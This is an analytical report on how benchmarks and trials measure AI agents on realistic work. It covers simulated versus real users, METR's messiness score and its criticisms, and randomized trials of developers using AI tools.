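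Two studies have replaced simulated partners with real people. Both used τ-bench, a predecessor of the τ²-bench telecom tasks. In τ-bench, an agent serves customers of an airline or a shop. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. The models were more cooperative than the people and more like one another. They tended to give all the relevant information at the start, showed little real uncertainty, and changed course after an agent's mistake without raising the objection a person might have raised. Zhou and colleagues conclude that this "easy mode" gives agents higher success rates than they achieve with real people.

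They also combined six measures of similarity to human customers into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while one group of people scored 92.7 when compared with another. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers, so switching to a newer model may not solve the problem.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that tests with simulated customers can either understate or overstate how often a model succeeds with real people. They chose 18 shop tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, based on how often GPT-4o had succeeded in five attempts with a simulated customer. GPT-4o then served real people on the same tasks. It succeeded 30.8% of the time with participants from the United States on tasks it had never solved with the simulated customer, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had solved in three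 of five attempts.

Part of the first difference may be a selection effect. Five failures in a row can be bad luck, so the agent would probably have done better on some of those tasks if it had tried again with the same simulated customer. Across all six levels, its success rate was 50% with the simulated customer, by construction, and 45.2% with the American participants. The simulated average was only about five points too high because the errors at individual levels, which averaged 15 points, partly cancelled out.

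Testing with a single simulated partner also misses differences between people. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. GPT-4o's success rate on the full set of 115 shop tasks also depended on which model played the customer. It was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

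The participants in both studies played customers, not colleagues, and had their instructions in front of them. Unlike a busy finance director, they had no reason to leave a message unanswered. The studies therefore can't show how much worse agents perform when people are unavailable or when two colleagues want different things.

Real colleagues can also be more helpful than simulated ones. If Alex had noticed the next morning that Chen Xinyi had heard nothing, he might have reminded the agent. In the laptop example, a recruiter might volunteer that one of the new employees is having second thoughts. A simulated colleague that only answers questions doesn't help in this way, so replacing it with a real one could raise some scores as well as lower others.

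### Tasks in a company with a past

*TheAgentCompany* includes colleagues but largely omits links between tasks. Hua and Lian (2026) point out in *WorkWorlds* that the benchmark's tasks use the same websites, but each one creates or resets its own environment. If the agent omits a project code in one task, later tasks are unaffected. The company also has no history of operations beyond the data the tasks need.

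Hua and Lian took the opposite approach and built the company before adding the tasks. They used disguised records from a real pharmaceutical company, gave the agent the access rights of a particular employee on a particular date, and then added a task based on something that had happened there. Two industry experts wrote eight tasks with 72 grading criteria. For each task, the experts also picked the files they thought an agent would need, as someone would for an ordinary benchmark.

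Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol attempted the tasks under both conditions, in 192 runs altogether.

| | Files picked by an expert | Everything the employee could see |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria met | 76.7% | 68.0% |
| Agent read the necessary evidence | 90.4% | 72.8% |
| Criteria met when the agent had read the evidence | 82.7% | 84.2% |
| Files and records read per run | 15.2 | 28.6 |

The experts picked a median of nine items, whereas some employees could see 775 files. The agents used the evidence about equally well in both conditions but found it less often among hundreds of other files. This difference in how often they found it was large enough to account for the whole difference in scores. The 8.7-point drop is uncertain because there were only eight tasks (95% interval: 1.0 to 15.6 points), and on one task the agents did better with all the files.

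The agents in this experiment often failed to find information they had access to. Independent reviewers had checked that the employee's files contained enough evidence for every criterion. Giving an agent access to a company's entire file store may therefore solve less of the context problem than it seems to, although the loss here was moderate.

Several tasks can also share a set of files without depending on one another. In APEX-Agents, which Hua and Lian consider the closest existing benchmark to theirs, experts build a project with files and tools and then write multiple tasks about it. The agent sees the same files whichever employee it stands in for, and the project has no dates. Mercor's *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard* reports a first-attempt success rate of 43.5% for Claude Opus 5.

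*FinEvo-Bench* (2026) tests a different link between tasks, the experience that a worker carries from one case to the next. Agents handle a series of related financial cases and keep notes or reusable procedures. With this experience, the average scores of four agent programs rose by 9 to 19 points, and they broke fewer compliance rules. These gains are larger than those from most of the coding memory systems, perhaps because similar financial cases repeatedly require the same procedures. But the researchers shuffled the order of the cases, so the benchmark measures how well agents learn from earlier work more than how well they handle tasks that depend on its results. In the laptop example, an agent might learn from previous orders that the finance director wants three quotes, but it would still need the current hiring list.

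### Workspaces that change during the job

Some benchmarks from 2026 change the workspace while the agent is using it. The tasks in *ClawMark* (2026) run over several simulated days, during which emails arrive, schedules move and records change. The agent is told about some of these changes but not others. The recruit's withdrawal would arrive by email, for example, but the price in the supplier's spreadsheet would change without notice. An agent that read the price on Monday has to think to check it again before placing the order on Thursday.

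*Cowork-Gym* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added a simulated user who talks to the agent and edits the shared files directly, so the agent can't assume that a document still contains what it wrote. Zou and colleagues generated about 64,900 practice tasks automatically and used evidence from trial runs to repair faulty ones. Automatic generation does not ensure that the simulated interruptions resemble those in an office.

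In both cases, someone still gives the agent a job. *AutoBuddy* (2026) gives the agent less direction. It places the agent in an employee's workspace, with dated events, access rights and messages from colleagues, and requires it to work out what needs doing. In one example, an engineer must choose which of two trained models to promote. Run B has the lowest error, but it used more training data than the others, so the right choice is Run A, the best of the comparable runs.

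### Four ways of constructing a task

Benchmark makers cannot easily include all these features and still control the task. *Work Agents*, an October 2026 survey by Xu, Du and colleagues, divides benchmarks into four groups by how their makers construct the tasks.

| How the task originates | Examples | What this preserves | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expert designs it | GAIA, FinQA | Precise control over difficulty and requirements | May omit the interactions of a real assignment |
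| Researchers convert a real request | SWE-bench | Real content and work objects, such as a repository | Covers only what the source contains and the filters keep |
| Researchers build it in working software | WebArena, OSWorld | The need to operate applications and change their state | Covers only the states that the software can represent and a program can check |
| Researchers reproduce professional work | TheAgentCompany, GDPval | Multi-step work with several files or systems | Construction and grading are expensive |

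The last group comes closest to a complete assignment, but a benchmark in it may have none of the features in the laptop example. GDPval is in that group but leaves out work that depends on communication between people.

The survey also distinguishes work by whether the agent's responsibility ends when it delivers a result. In SWE-bench, the agent's work is over once it submits a change and the tests run. An agent that orders laptops may later have to amend the order, chase the supplier and correct the invoice. Even a benchmark with long, realistic tasks can stop at the first delivery.

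### Freelance projects with a complete brief

Freelance work is a useful comparison because many clients hire an outsider for one project and never bring them into the company. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects for *Remote Labor Index*, mostly from freelancers who had already done the work for clients. The projects include animation, product design, architecture, audio editing and data analysis. The median project took the original professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the averages were 28.9 hours and about $633.

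An agent gets the written brief and the input files. Three people then compare its result with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the proportion of projects that pass.

| Agent (October 2025) | Automation rate | Combined price of completed projects |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | $1,720 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | $1,280 |
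| Grok 4 | 2.1% | $858 |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | $1,180 |
| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | $520 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | $210 |

Manus's 2.5% corresponds to six projects. Their combined price was $1,720, about 1.2% of the almost $144,000 for the whole set, so the projects it completed were cheaper than average. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these scores don't measure what agents can do now.

The absence of colleagues cannot explain the low scores. The professional who had done each project supplied its brief and files, and Mazeika and colleagues checked that these were sufficient. They excluded projects that required teamwork or contact with the client. A freelancer might still have left out something the client had said, but many of the failures did not depend on such details. Agents submitted an eight-second video when the brief called for eight minutes, drew a house that looked different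 from each angle, and produced files that would not open. About 36% of the results were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files. Poor quality, which affected 46%, may partly reflect unwritten professional standards.

Mazeika et al. describe models as close to human level on GDPval, which also involves no work with colleagues. The Remote Labor Index differs from GDPval in the length of its projects and especially in the kind of work, since much of it requires an agent to judge images, sound or three-dimensional designs. An agent can therefore do very badly on real, paid work because it lacks the ability, even when it has all the context it needs.

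### Why short tasks remain unautomated

People still write five-minute emails themselves, which is puzzling if agents can do hour-long programming tasks. Epoch AI offered three explanations in 2025, only one of which concerns missing context.

One explanation is that a time horizon applies only to the kind of task used to measure it. When the best systems had a horizon of about an hour on METR's mostly software-related tasks, they scored only a little over 40% on OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks that took people a median of 112 seconds. The low scores on the Remote Labor Index also fit this explanation.

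Epoch AI also argues that a 50% success rate is far too low for most work. With a β of 0.6, the time-horizon formula gives an agent with a one-hour horizon a 99% chance of success only on tasks that take about 18 seconds or less. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, the limit is still less than four minutes. Epoch AI acknowledges that these extrapolations go well beyond what the data can support. People also make mistakes, and METR's contractors completed only about half of the hour-long tasks they attempted, although some gave up early because of boredom or the way METR paid them.

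The remaining explanation is that real tasks are linked to other tasks. Epoch AI's example is a researcher's inbox. To answer an email about a possible job, an AI system needs information about whether the researcher is interested and when they are free. To follow up on a project, it needs the details of an earlier conversation between two people. The system can write a fluent reply in seconds, but what the reply should say depends on facts and preferences from the rest of the researcher's life.

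Some of this context, such as access to a calendar, is easy to supply. A record of every conversation in the office would be much harder to provide, because people would have to accept constant recording and the company would have to protect the recordings. Epoch AI expects that companies will often have to reorganise their work before they can automate such tasks.

The argument is plausible, but a handful of emails from one inbox cannot show how common the problem is, and Epoch AI says it is hard to estimate how much each explanation matters. People may also underuse the tools. Epoch AI cites a survey in which 27% of respondents had never intentionally used AI at work. Of these, 58% said the tools were not helpful, required or used in their job, while 14% said they did not understand how to use them. This is weak evidence against underuse as the main cause, because people who have never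 tried a tool may misjudge how helpful it would be.

When a job is split into shorter tasks, the tasks still depend on each other. An agent could list the new employees, compare laptop prices, write to the finance director and complete the order form, each in a few minutes and without a mistake. It would still order one laptop too many if a new employee withdrew after the first step and nobody told it.

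## METR's messiness score and what it predicts

The laptop order is difficult because several people hold parts of the answer and the facts change while the agent waits. Kwa and colleagues at METR tried to measure how much features like these matter. In their time-horizon paper, they counted the messy features of each benchmark task and checked whether agents did worse on messier tasks than their length would predict.

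They list five differences between their tasks and real ones:

- A program scores every task.
- No task requires an agent to cooperate or compete with other autonomous agents.
- Few tasks require an agent to use a limited resource carefully.
- Very few tasks punish a single mistake. METR avoided such tasks partly because they would have made human times more expensive to collect.
- The surroundings usually stay the same unless the agent changes them.

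### Sixteen yes-or-no questions

Kwa and colleagues turned these differences and several others into 16 yes-or-no questions. Two contractors and a METR researcher answered them for 97 tasks from the HCAST suite and seven machine learning research tasks from RE-Bench. Each yes adds one point, so a task's messiness score can range from 0 to 16.

The table below puts the questions in plain words and applies them to METR's eight-hour task of speeding up a trade-testing program with graphics-processor code, and to the laptop order. The points are rough estimates based on METR's definitions, not METR's own ratings.

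| Kind | Feature that adds a point | Concerns context? | Graphics task | Laptop order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | The task comes from real life or represents a whole real job, and nobody has simplified it | No | 1 | 1 |
| Judging the result | Scoring is not entirely automatic | Partly | 0 | 1 |
| Judging the result | A result could meet the stated conditions and still be useless, and the scoring checks for this | Yes | 0 | 1 |
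| Judging the result | Hidden or vague scoring criteria make it unclear what to do | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Judging the result | The task provides no way to check the answer along the way | No | 1 | 1 |
| Finding things out | The agent must gather information it could not know in advance | Partly | 0 | 1 |
| Finding things out | It is hard to tell whether the agent's actions caused an effect | No | 0 | 0 |
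| Finding things out | An unusual constraint or property causes much of the difficulty | No | 0 | 0 |
| Limits and mistakes | The agent must ration something that it cannot replace | No | 0 | 1 |
| Limits and mistakes | The agent cannot easily return to the starting point | No | 0 | 1 |
| Limits and mistakes | A weak worker would be fairly likely to make an early mistake that permanently lowers the score | No | 0 | 0 |
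| Surroundings | Things change even if the agent does nothing | Partly | 0 | 1 |
| Surroundings | The agent must coordinate with others, or manage several processes, in real time | Partly | 0 | 0 |
| Surroundings | An opponent exploits the agent's weaknesses | No | 0 | 0 |
| The agent itself | The agent must modify itself or make its own tools or data | No | 0 | 0 |
| The agent itself | The agent must improve its own abilities across many kinds of task | No | 0 | 0 |
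| | **Total** | | **2** | **9** |

The graphics task has a stated target, and a program measures the result. It gets one messiness point because it represents a real programming job, and arguably another because the agent must do some work to check that the faster program still behaves correctly.

The laptop order gets points for its budget, changing prices, unstated requirements and the need to ask people for information. Two of its zeros are debatable. Waiting for colleagues to reply might count as real-time coordination, and a weak worker might make an early promise that the company can't take back. A strict rater could therefore give it 11.

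Only two of the 16 questions are directly about unstated requirements, and none covers whether a task needs an insider's knowledge. No task in METR's suite would have met that criterion, because a human had completed each one from its instructions. The score can therefore miss the kind of context that maintainers have. For example, no agent in METR's pull-request experiment fixed the one-sentence issue about bootstrapping, yet by these definitions that issue would score perhaps 3 or 4, about the same as an average benchmark task.

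### From task length to a slope

Messy tasks also tend to be long, so Kwa and colleagues needed to separate the effects of messiness and length. They used the time-horizon formula to predict agents' success rate on each HCAST task from its length alone. They then calculated the difference between the actual and predicted rates, and fitted a straight line relating that difference to the messiness score.

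The slope of the line is −0.081 and its R-squared is 0.251. To know what a slope of −0.081 means, one has to know what the remainder is, and the appendices give two definitions. The caption of the graph that shows the relationship defines "excess success rate" as

observed success − predicted success

A later appendix, about how strongly different models' results resemble one another, defines it as

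(observed success − predicted success) / predicted success

Under the first definition, one more point of messiness is associated with a success rate 8.1 percentage points lower. Under the second, the success rate is lower by 8.1% of the formula's prediction. The first definition probably applies here, since it accompanies the graph of this relationship. METR writes that an extra point reduces success "by roughly 8.1%", which would fit either definition.

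Suppose two tasks each take a human an hour and the formula gives an agent a 50% chance on both, but one has a messiness score of 2 and the other a score of 6. To turn the slope into success rates, assume that a task with the average score of 3.2 has no remainder.

| Definition of the remainder | Task with a score of 2 | Task with a score of 6 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 60% | 27% | 32 points |
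| Ratio | 55% | 39% | 16 points |

Under the first definition, the tidier task scores 50 + 8.1 × (3.2 − 2), or about 60, and the messier one scores 50 − 8.1 × (6 − 3.2), or about 27. If β is 0.6 in the time-horizon formula, four points of messiness can therefore lower the result about as much as making a task five times longer, such as from one hour to five.

The same arithmetic can give impossible success rates on harder tasks. If the formula predicts 20% for both tasks, the first definition gives the messier one a success rate of about −3%. Kwa and colleagues describe the straight line as an approximation that gives a rough idea of the effect's size.

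The R-squared means that the messiness score accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the remainders. This is not a quarter of all failures, because METR had already removed the variation that task length predicts. The other three quarters come from differences the score does not capture, including chance.

The relationship is unlikely to be due to chance. If the 97 HCAST tasks were independent, a slope of −0.081 with this R-squared would have a 95% interval of about −0.11 to −0.05. But the tasks belong to 46 families of similar tasks, and treating each family as a single observation widens the interval to about −0.12 to −0.04.

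### Why messier tasks might be harder for agents

Kwa and colleagues also read records of agents' work, which suggest some reasons for the effect. Agents often could not tell whether their solution was right when they had no tests or other easy way to check it. In two of the hardest tasks for their length, the agent had to work out a hidden function, and each probe of the function used up a limited resource.

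Agents also tended to guess before looking. In one task, the instructions pointed to a file in the workspace that described an interface the agents had to use. Even the agents that succeeded usually began by guessing addresses for the interface, and opened the file only after an error. An agent with this habit would do badly in an office where a wrong guess produces no error message.

One small experiment gave the opposite result. In the original task, the agent or human had to find "the AR report" among many nested folders and answer a question about it. METR made a messier version by replacing the folder names with random numbers, giving the files meaningless names, and removing the report's name from the question.

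| Version | Human time | o1's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24 minutes | 34% |
| Scrambled | 53 minutes | 50% |

Humans took more than twice as long with the scrambled files, but OpenAI's o1 did better. Based on the human times alone, the time-horizon formula with a β of 0.6 predicts that o1's success rate would fall from 60% to 43%. The real report was called the "ARA report", and o1 often searched for "AR report", found nothing and guessed. The scrambled files didn't have the misleading name, so o1 searched more widely.

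METR ran about a hundred attempts across the two versions. If it divided them evenly, a 16-point difference could be due to chance. Still, the example shows that messiness can slow people down without hurting an agent's performance, and that a detail that looks helpful can mislead an agent.

Messiness also affects how long humans take. A feature that makes a task twice as hard for everyone lengthens the contractors' times, so the formula already predicts less success. The slope of −0.081 covers only the extra difficulty for agents, so it understates the full effect of messiness on their success.

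### What a single total hides

The score gives every feature the same weight. An opponent who exploits mistakes adds one point, and so does the lack of a ready-made way to check the answer. Two tasks can both score 3 with no features in common. The average drop of 8.1 points could come from a few features that each lower the success rate by 20 points and many that have no effect.

The effects of individual features are hard to separate because the features occur together. A task with an opponent usually also has changing surroundings, and a task that uses up a limited resource is often impossible to restart. A regression on all 16 features would give very uncertain estimates for the rarer ones, because there are only 97 tasks from 46 families.

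Several messiness features must be very rare in METR's tasks, since METR lists them among five differences between its tasks and real ones. The regression can therefore provide little evidence about these features, even though the comparison with real work depends most on them.

The ratings also depend on judgement. To decide whether a task allows irreversible mistakes, for instance, a rater must estimate whether a worker weaker than 80% of people in the field would have more than a 20% chance of doing permanent damage in the first half of the job. Kwa and colleagues don't report how often their three raters agreed. Random disagreement would make the measured slope shallower than the true one. If a fifth of the variation in the scores were random error, the corrected slope would be about −0.10.

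METR subtracts a prediction based on task length before fitting the slope, which may also make the slope too shallow. Longer tasks tend to be messier, so the prediction already includes some of the effect of messiness, and subtracting it removes that part. In an ordinary linear regression, a correlation of r between length and messiness would multiply the slope by 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.5, a measured slope of −0.081 would correspond to a true slope of about −0.11.

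METR also introduced a bias in the opposite direction by choosing features that it thought would make tasks harder for the agents it was studying. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the list somewhat adversarial and may exaggerate the effect of messiness. They also expect adjustments based on the score to work less well for models released much earlier or later. For example, a model from late 2026 may have learned to look for missing files, in which case having to gather information would reduce its success rate less than it reduced o1's.

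The −0.081 figure shows that agents from 2023 to 2025 had trouble with some combination of features beyond task length. For the reasons above, it doesn't measure how much missing context reduces an agent's performance.

### Similar progress on tidy and messy tasks

METR also split the tasks into a messier half and a tidier half and compared progress on each. Models succeeded less often on the messier half but improved at a similar rate. On tasks that take humans less than an hour, success rates on both halves rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025. Kwa and colleagues found no sign that progress on the messier tasks had levelled off.

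This finding matters more for forecasts than the lower success rates. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which horizons start at o1's 39 minutes and double every 218 days, reaching one month of work in 4.8 years. If o1's horizon on real work were half as long, that date would come 0.6 years later, but if horizons on real work took twice as long to double, it would come 4.8 years later.

But equal gains in percentage points don't guarantee equal growth in horizons. Suppose success rises from 5% to 45% on messy tasks and from 40% to 80% on tidy ones. With a β of 0.6, the first gain corresponds to about 4.6 doublings of the horizon and the second to about 3. In this example, the horizon would have grown faster on messy tasks. Some other starting points would give the opposite result.

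The comparison also covers a narrow range of messiness. The average score is 3.2 and no task scores above 8, so many tasks in the "messier" half probably score only 4 or 5. METR estimates that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Even the laptop order, which is routine office work, scores higher than every task in the suite.

METR's line is of little use for predicting success on such work. A score of 12 is 8.8 points above the average of 3.2, so extending the line would lower the success rate by 71 percentage points. A task on which an agent would otherwise have an even chance would then have a success rate of −21%, which is impossible. The effect must therefore flatten out or change form somewhere, and the data don't show where. With the ratio definition, the same task would have a success rate of about 14%.

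The trend might also change at higher messiness scores because of the link METR has pointed out between automatic scoring and training. Programs score METR's messier tasks too, so reinforcement learning could have improved results on both the messier and less messy halves. The training signal is weaker when people have to judge the result or when it becomes clear only months later. Progress on tasks with a messiness score of 12 could therefore be slower, even if progress was the same at scores of 2 and 5.

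However, some general skills should help no matter how messy the task is. An agent that learns to read the instructions before guessing will waste less effort in both a benchmark workspace and a company's files. The similar trend on messier tasks is modest evidence for this, since performance on them could have plateaued but did not.

The choice of tasks can affect a measured trend even when all the tasks are tidy. When METR moved to its larger suite in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days. METR (2026) thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The change was well within the margin of error, but it came from replacing only some of the self-contained tasks with other self-contained tasks. A suite of work like the laptop order would differ far more from the original suite.

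### Witkin's criticism

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. On the half of METR's tasks with the higher messiness scores, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. One of Witkin's main points is that METR should have treated this as its main result, because METR itself considers messier tasks more like real ones.

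The 30% figure reflects task length as well as messiness, because messier tasks are usually longer and agents do worse on long tasks even when they are tidy. On messier tasks of under an hour, success had risen by 40 points by May 2025, so the success rate must have been at least 40%. The regression is a better guide to the effect of messiness because it adjusts for length. Witkin is right that the main chart leaves out a large effect, but even his preferred graph stops at a messiness score of 8.

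Witkin's other criticisms are about the suite more generally. About a third of the original HCAST tasks have public solutions, which models may have seen in training. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 HCAST task families that METR used. Of those 35, eleven contain tasks with public solutions, and another ten contain public tasks without public solutions. If models remember some answers, their scores on those tasks would overstate their skill.

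Witkin also objects to METR's human completion times. METR had 286 successful attempts for the 97 HCAST tasks, or about three per task, and it recruited the contractors who attempted them mainly through its employees' professional networks. He argues that so few people from one network can't represent software engineers in general. He adds that METR paid them by the hour, so they earned more if they took longer.

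Contractors received $50 to $100 an hour. Those who succeeded at a task also received a bonus of half their hourly rate times the average time for the task, and the fastest of them received a further bonus of their full hourly rate times that average.

Suppose a task takes two hours on average and contractors are paid $80 an hour. A contractor who succeeds in an hour and a half and is the fastest earns $120 in wages and $240 in bonuses, or $360 in total. One who succeeds in three hours earns $240 in wages and an $80 bonus, or $320. Contractors who expected to be fastest therefore had good reason to hurry, but those who didn't could earn another $80 by working an extra hour.

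METR does not appear to have answered Witkin directly, but it had already discussed several of these problems in its paper. Kwa and colleagues thought the pay scheme had the opposite effect, encouraging contractors to guess quickly or give up so that they could move on to tasks with better expected pay. Because METR counts only successful attempts, the recorded times for long tasks may then be too short, which would make agents look weaker than they are.

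METR also tested how much the results depend on the human times by repeating the analysis with only the best time for each task, only the worst, and only the contractors whose ability it trusted most. The results stayed broadly the same. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would not change. An error that grew with task length would change the doubling time, and the checks are less reassuring about the longest tasks.

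In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 literally, though she considers METR's software benchmarks among the hardest and best available. This is partly because METR more often had to estimate human times for the longest tasks. The horizon's 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Lee reports that Cotra's METR colleague David Rein has described the measurement as "extremely noisy".

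METR's response to the concern that agents may have memorised solutions is weaker. METR keeps most of its tasks private, but that does not help when a solution was already public. The pull-request experiment is better evidence, because agents did about as well as expected on issues they could not have memorised. But the experiment included so few issues that a moderate effect of memorisation on other tasks could easily go unnoticed.

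None of this makes up for the lack of realistic tasks. Kwa and colleagues said in the paper that accurate forecasts might require benchmarks built to be more realistic. They and Witkin therefore disagree more about the value of the existing trend than about the limits of the suite.

### Newer tasks that require judgement

The November 2026 capability report by Kinniment and colleagues adds some tasks of the kind METR's first suite lacked. According to Newsroom America, models failed to design a useful evaluation and did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

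The philosophy task helps distinguish poor judgement from missing context, which the evaluation-design task cannot do. A philosophical argument is usually contained in the text, so a capable outsider can assess it without knowing anything about METR. Poor results on this task suggest that models have some trouble with judgement even when they have the relevant material, though the models may instead have failed to match the unwritten standards of whoever decided which scores were right.

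The report also found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, while models remained weaker at work requiring judgement than at coding. This fits the messiness data, where agents did worse on messier tasks, but it does not settle whether the trends are the same, because a single round of results cannot show a rate of change. A score of zero is especially uninformative, since models could improve a good deal before producing their first useful evaluation.

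Computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, one of the researchers who had agents write the two rejected papers, welcomed METR's move towards more creative tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them. If METR gives the same tasks to several generations of models and keeps the human standard fixed, it can compare rates of progress on tasks messier than any in its first suite.

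## METR's trials of developers working with AI

Benchmark makers try to make their tasks more like real work by adding messiness. METR has also studied real work itself, by taking tasks that experienced developers already needed to do and randomly assigning which ones they could use AI for.

These trials time developers using AI tools, not agents working alone. The developer can give the AI context it lacks, correct its mistakes or ignore it, so missing context tends to slow the work rather than cause the task to fail.

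### A small web server written from scratch

An earlier experiment used a task that needed no context. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues recruited 95 freelance programmers in 2022 and randomly gave 45 of them GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. Everyone had to write a small HTTP server, a program that receives a browser's request for a page and returns either the page or an error code.

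The task was smaller than it sounds, because the program only had to read a request as text and produce the right response as text, without handling any network traffic. The instructions listed the error code for each kind of fault and even the number of line breaks at the end of a response. Participants could see the 12 tests that graded their work, and were timed until their code passed all of them.

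Among those who finished, programmers with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and those without it took 161. The often-quoted "56% faster" means that the Copilot group took 56% less time (95% interval 21% to 89%), so it worked about 2.3 times as fast. The four slowest participants all lacked Copilot, but the result remained without them.

Participants earned $160 if they finished within half an hour and $20 if they took more than two and a half hours, so they had good reason to stop as soon as the tests passed. Nobody graded the quality of the code. Peng and colleagues warn that the result may not apply to large collaborative projects.

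### 246 issues from the developers' own projects

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) also used random assignment but differed in almost every other way. METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. The projects were ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code on average, and most had strict standards for contributions.

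Each developer listed real issues they wanted to work on, splitting any that would take more than two hours. For each issue, they forecast how long it would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI. They did the work, submitted a pull request, made any changes the reviewer wanted, and reported how much time they had spent before and after the review.

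In one issue from the JavaScript library stdlib, a function for splitting text into sentences treated every exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence. The developer expected the fix to take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The issue was assigned by coin flip to be done without AI, and the fix took 24 minutes.

When the coin flip allowed AI, developers could use any AI tools they liked, or none. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the coin flip didn't allow AI, they could still use search engines but not generative AI.

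Developers defined the issues before the coin flip so that AI could not change what counted as a unit of work. Several earlier studies had counted lines of code or pull requests, and both can rise without anyone getting more done. An AI may write 50 lines where a person would write 30, and a developer may split one change into three pull requests.

### Why a difference of 34% became 19%

Becker and colleagues define the effect of AI as

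S = (expected time with AI allowed) / (expected time with AI not allowed) − 1

An S of −50% means issues take half as long when developers may use AI, and an S of 100% means they take twice as long. The developers completed 136 issues with AI allowed and 110 without. Simply comparing the average times gives an S of 34%.

That figure is too high because random assignment happened to put slightly harder issues in the AI group. The developers' forecasts show this, since they expected the AI-allowed issues to take longer than the others even without AI. The imbalance was not statistically significant, but it still affects the ratio.

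Suppose issues took 100 minutes on average without AI and 134 with it. If the AI-allowed issues were harder and would have taken 113 minutes without AI, AI explains only the rise from 113 to 134, which is 19%.

To make this correction, Becker and colleagues used a regression on the logarithm of the time. In simplified form, it is

log T = a + b × A + c × log F + error

where T is the time an issue took, F is the forecast time without AI, and A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not. The effect is then S = e^b − 1, and a b of about 0.174 gives 19%. Using logarithms also stops a few very long issues from dominating the result.

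METR (2026) gives the confidence interval as +2% to +39%, which implies a standard error of about 0.08 on the logarithmic scale and a p-value of about 0.03. The data are therefore compatible with almost no effect or a large slowdown, but not with the large time savings people had predicted.

| | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the work | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
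| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Measured | +19% |

The developers were good at predicting which issues would take longest. Their forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. They were wrong only about the effect of AI, which they overestimated, and weeks of using it hardly changed their estimates. Peng's participants instead underestimated their gain from Copilot, putting it at 35%.

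S measures the effect of being allowed to use AI. Screen recordings suggest that developers didn't use AI on about 16% of the issues where it was allowed. If being allowed to use it had no effect on those issues, the issues where they did use it took about 23% longer.

### Where the time went

Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings and analysed the 74 issues with reliable recordings. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI, checking its output and doing nothing visible on the screen.

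Developers spent about 9% of their time on AI-allowed issues reviewing and cleaning up AI output, and 4% waiting for it. If allowing AI made these issues take 19% longer, that 13% equals about 15% of the time they would have taken without it. The rest of the work then took roughly as long as the whole issue would have without AI, so the developers must have lost most of the time they saved on coding to prompting, idle time and other activities.

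The cost of checking helps to explain why AI might be least useful to the people who know a project best. Suppose a developer always tries AI first, spends 15 minutes prompting it and checking the result, and does the job by hand if the result is no good. The expected time is

15 + (1 − p) × T

where p is the chance that the AI's work is good enough and T is the time the job takes by hand. Trying AI first saves time only if p is greater than 15 / T. For a maintainer who could do the job in 20 minutes, the AI has to succeed more than 75% of the time. For a newcomer who needs 100 minutes, 15% is enough.

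Judging by METR's pull-request experiment, a gap this large is realistic. But a newcomer might need longer to check the result and might accept a change that a maintainer would reject.

### Five likely causes of the slowdown

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown. They judged that five probably contributed, six probably did not, and the evidence on the other ten was unclear. They call the analysis speculative because it depends on small subsets of the data and on what developers told them. The table's last column is a judgement based on METR's definition of context and is not part of the trial.

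| Likely cause | Evidence | Concerns context? |
|---|---|---|
| Too much optimism about AI | Developers still believed afterwards that it had saved them 20% | No |
| Familiarity with the project | More slowdown on familiar kinds of issue | Partly |
| Large and complex repositories | Developers said AI did worse in them | Partly |
| Unreliable AI output | Developers accepted less than 44% of it | Partly |
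| Tacit knowledge that the AI did not use | Developers' comments | Yes |

Developers didn't have to use AI, so any who noticed that it was wasting their time could have stopped, and S would then have been close to zero. Optimism can explain why they kept using it, but not why it wasted their time.

The evidence on familiarity comes from ratings that developers gave before starting an issue. AI slowed them down more when they had a lot of experience with the kind of task, and when they could handle the issue without looking anything up. Becker and colleagues call this moderate evidence, and they collected the ratings only for the later half of the issues.

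This comparison is useful because the developers, tools and projects are the same. But developers rated their expertise in the type of task, not their knowledge of the code. Someone who had written many parsers elsewhere could claim expertise on a parsing issue without knowing that part of the project especially well. The ratings therefore mix general skill with knowledge of the project's context.

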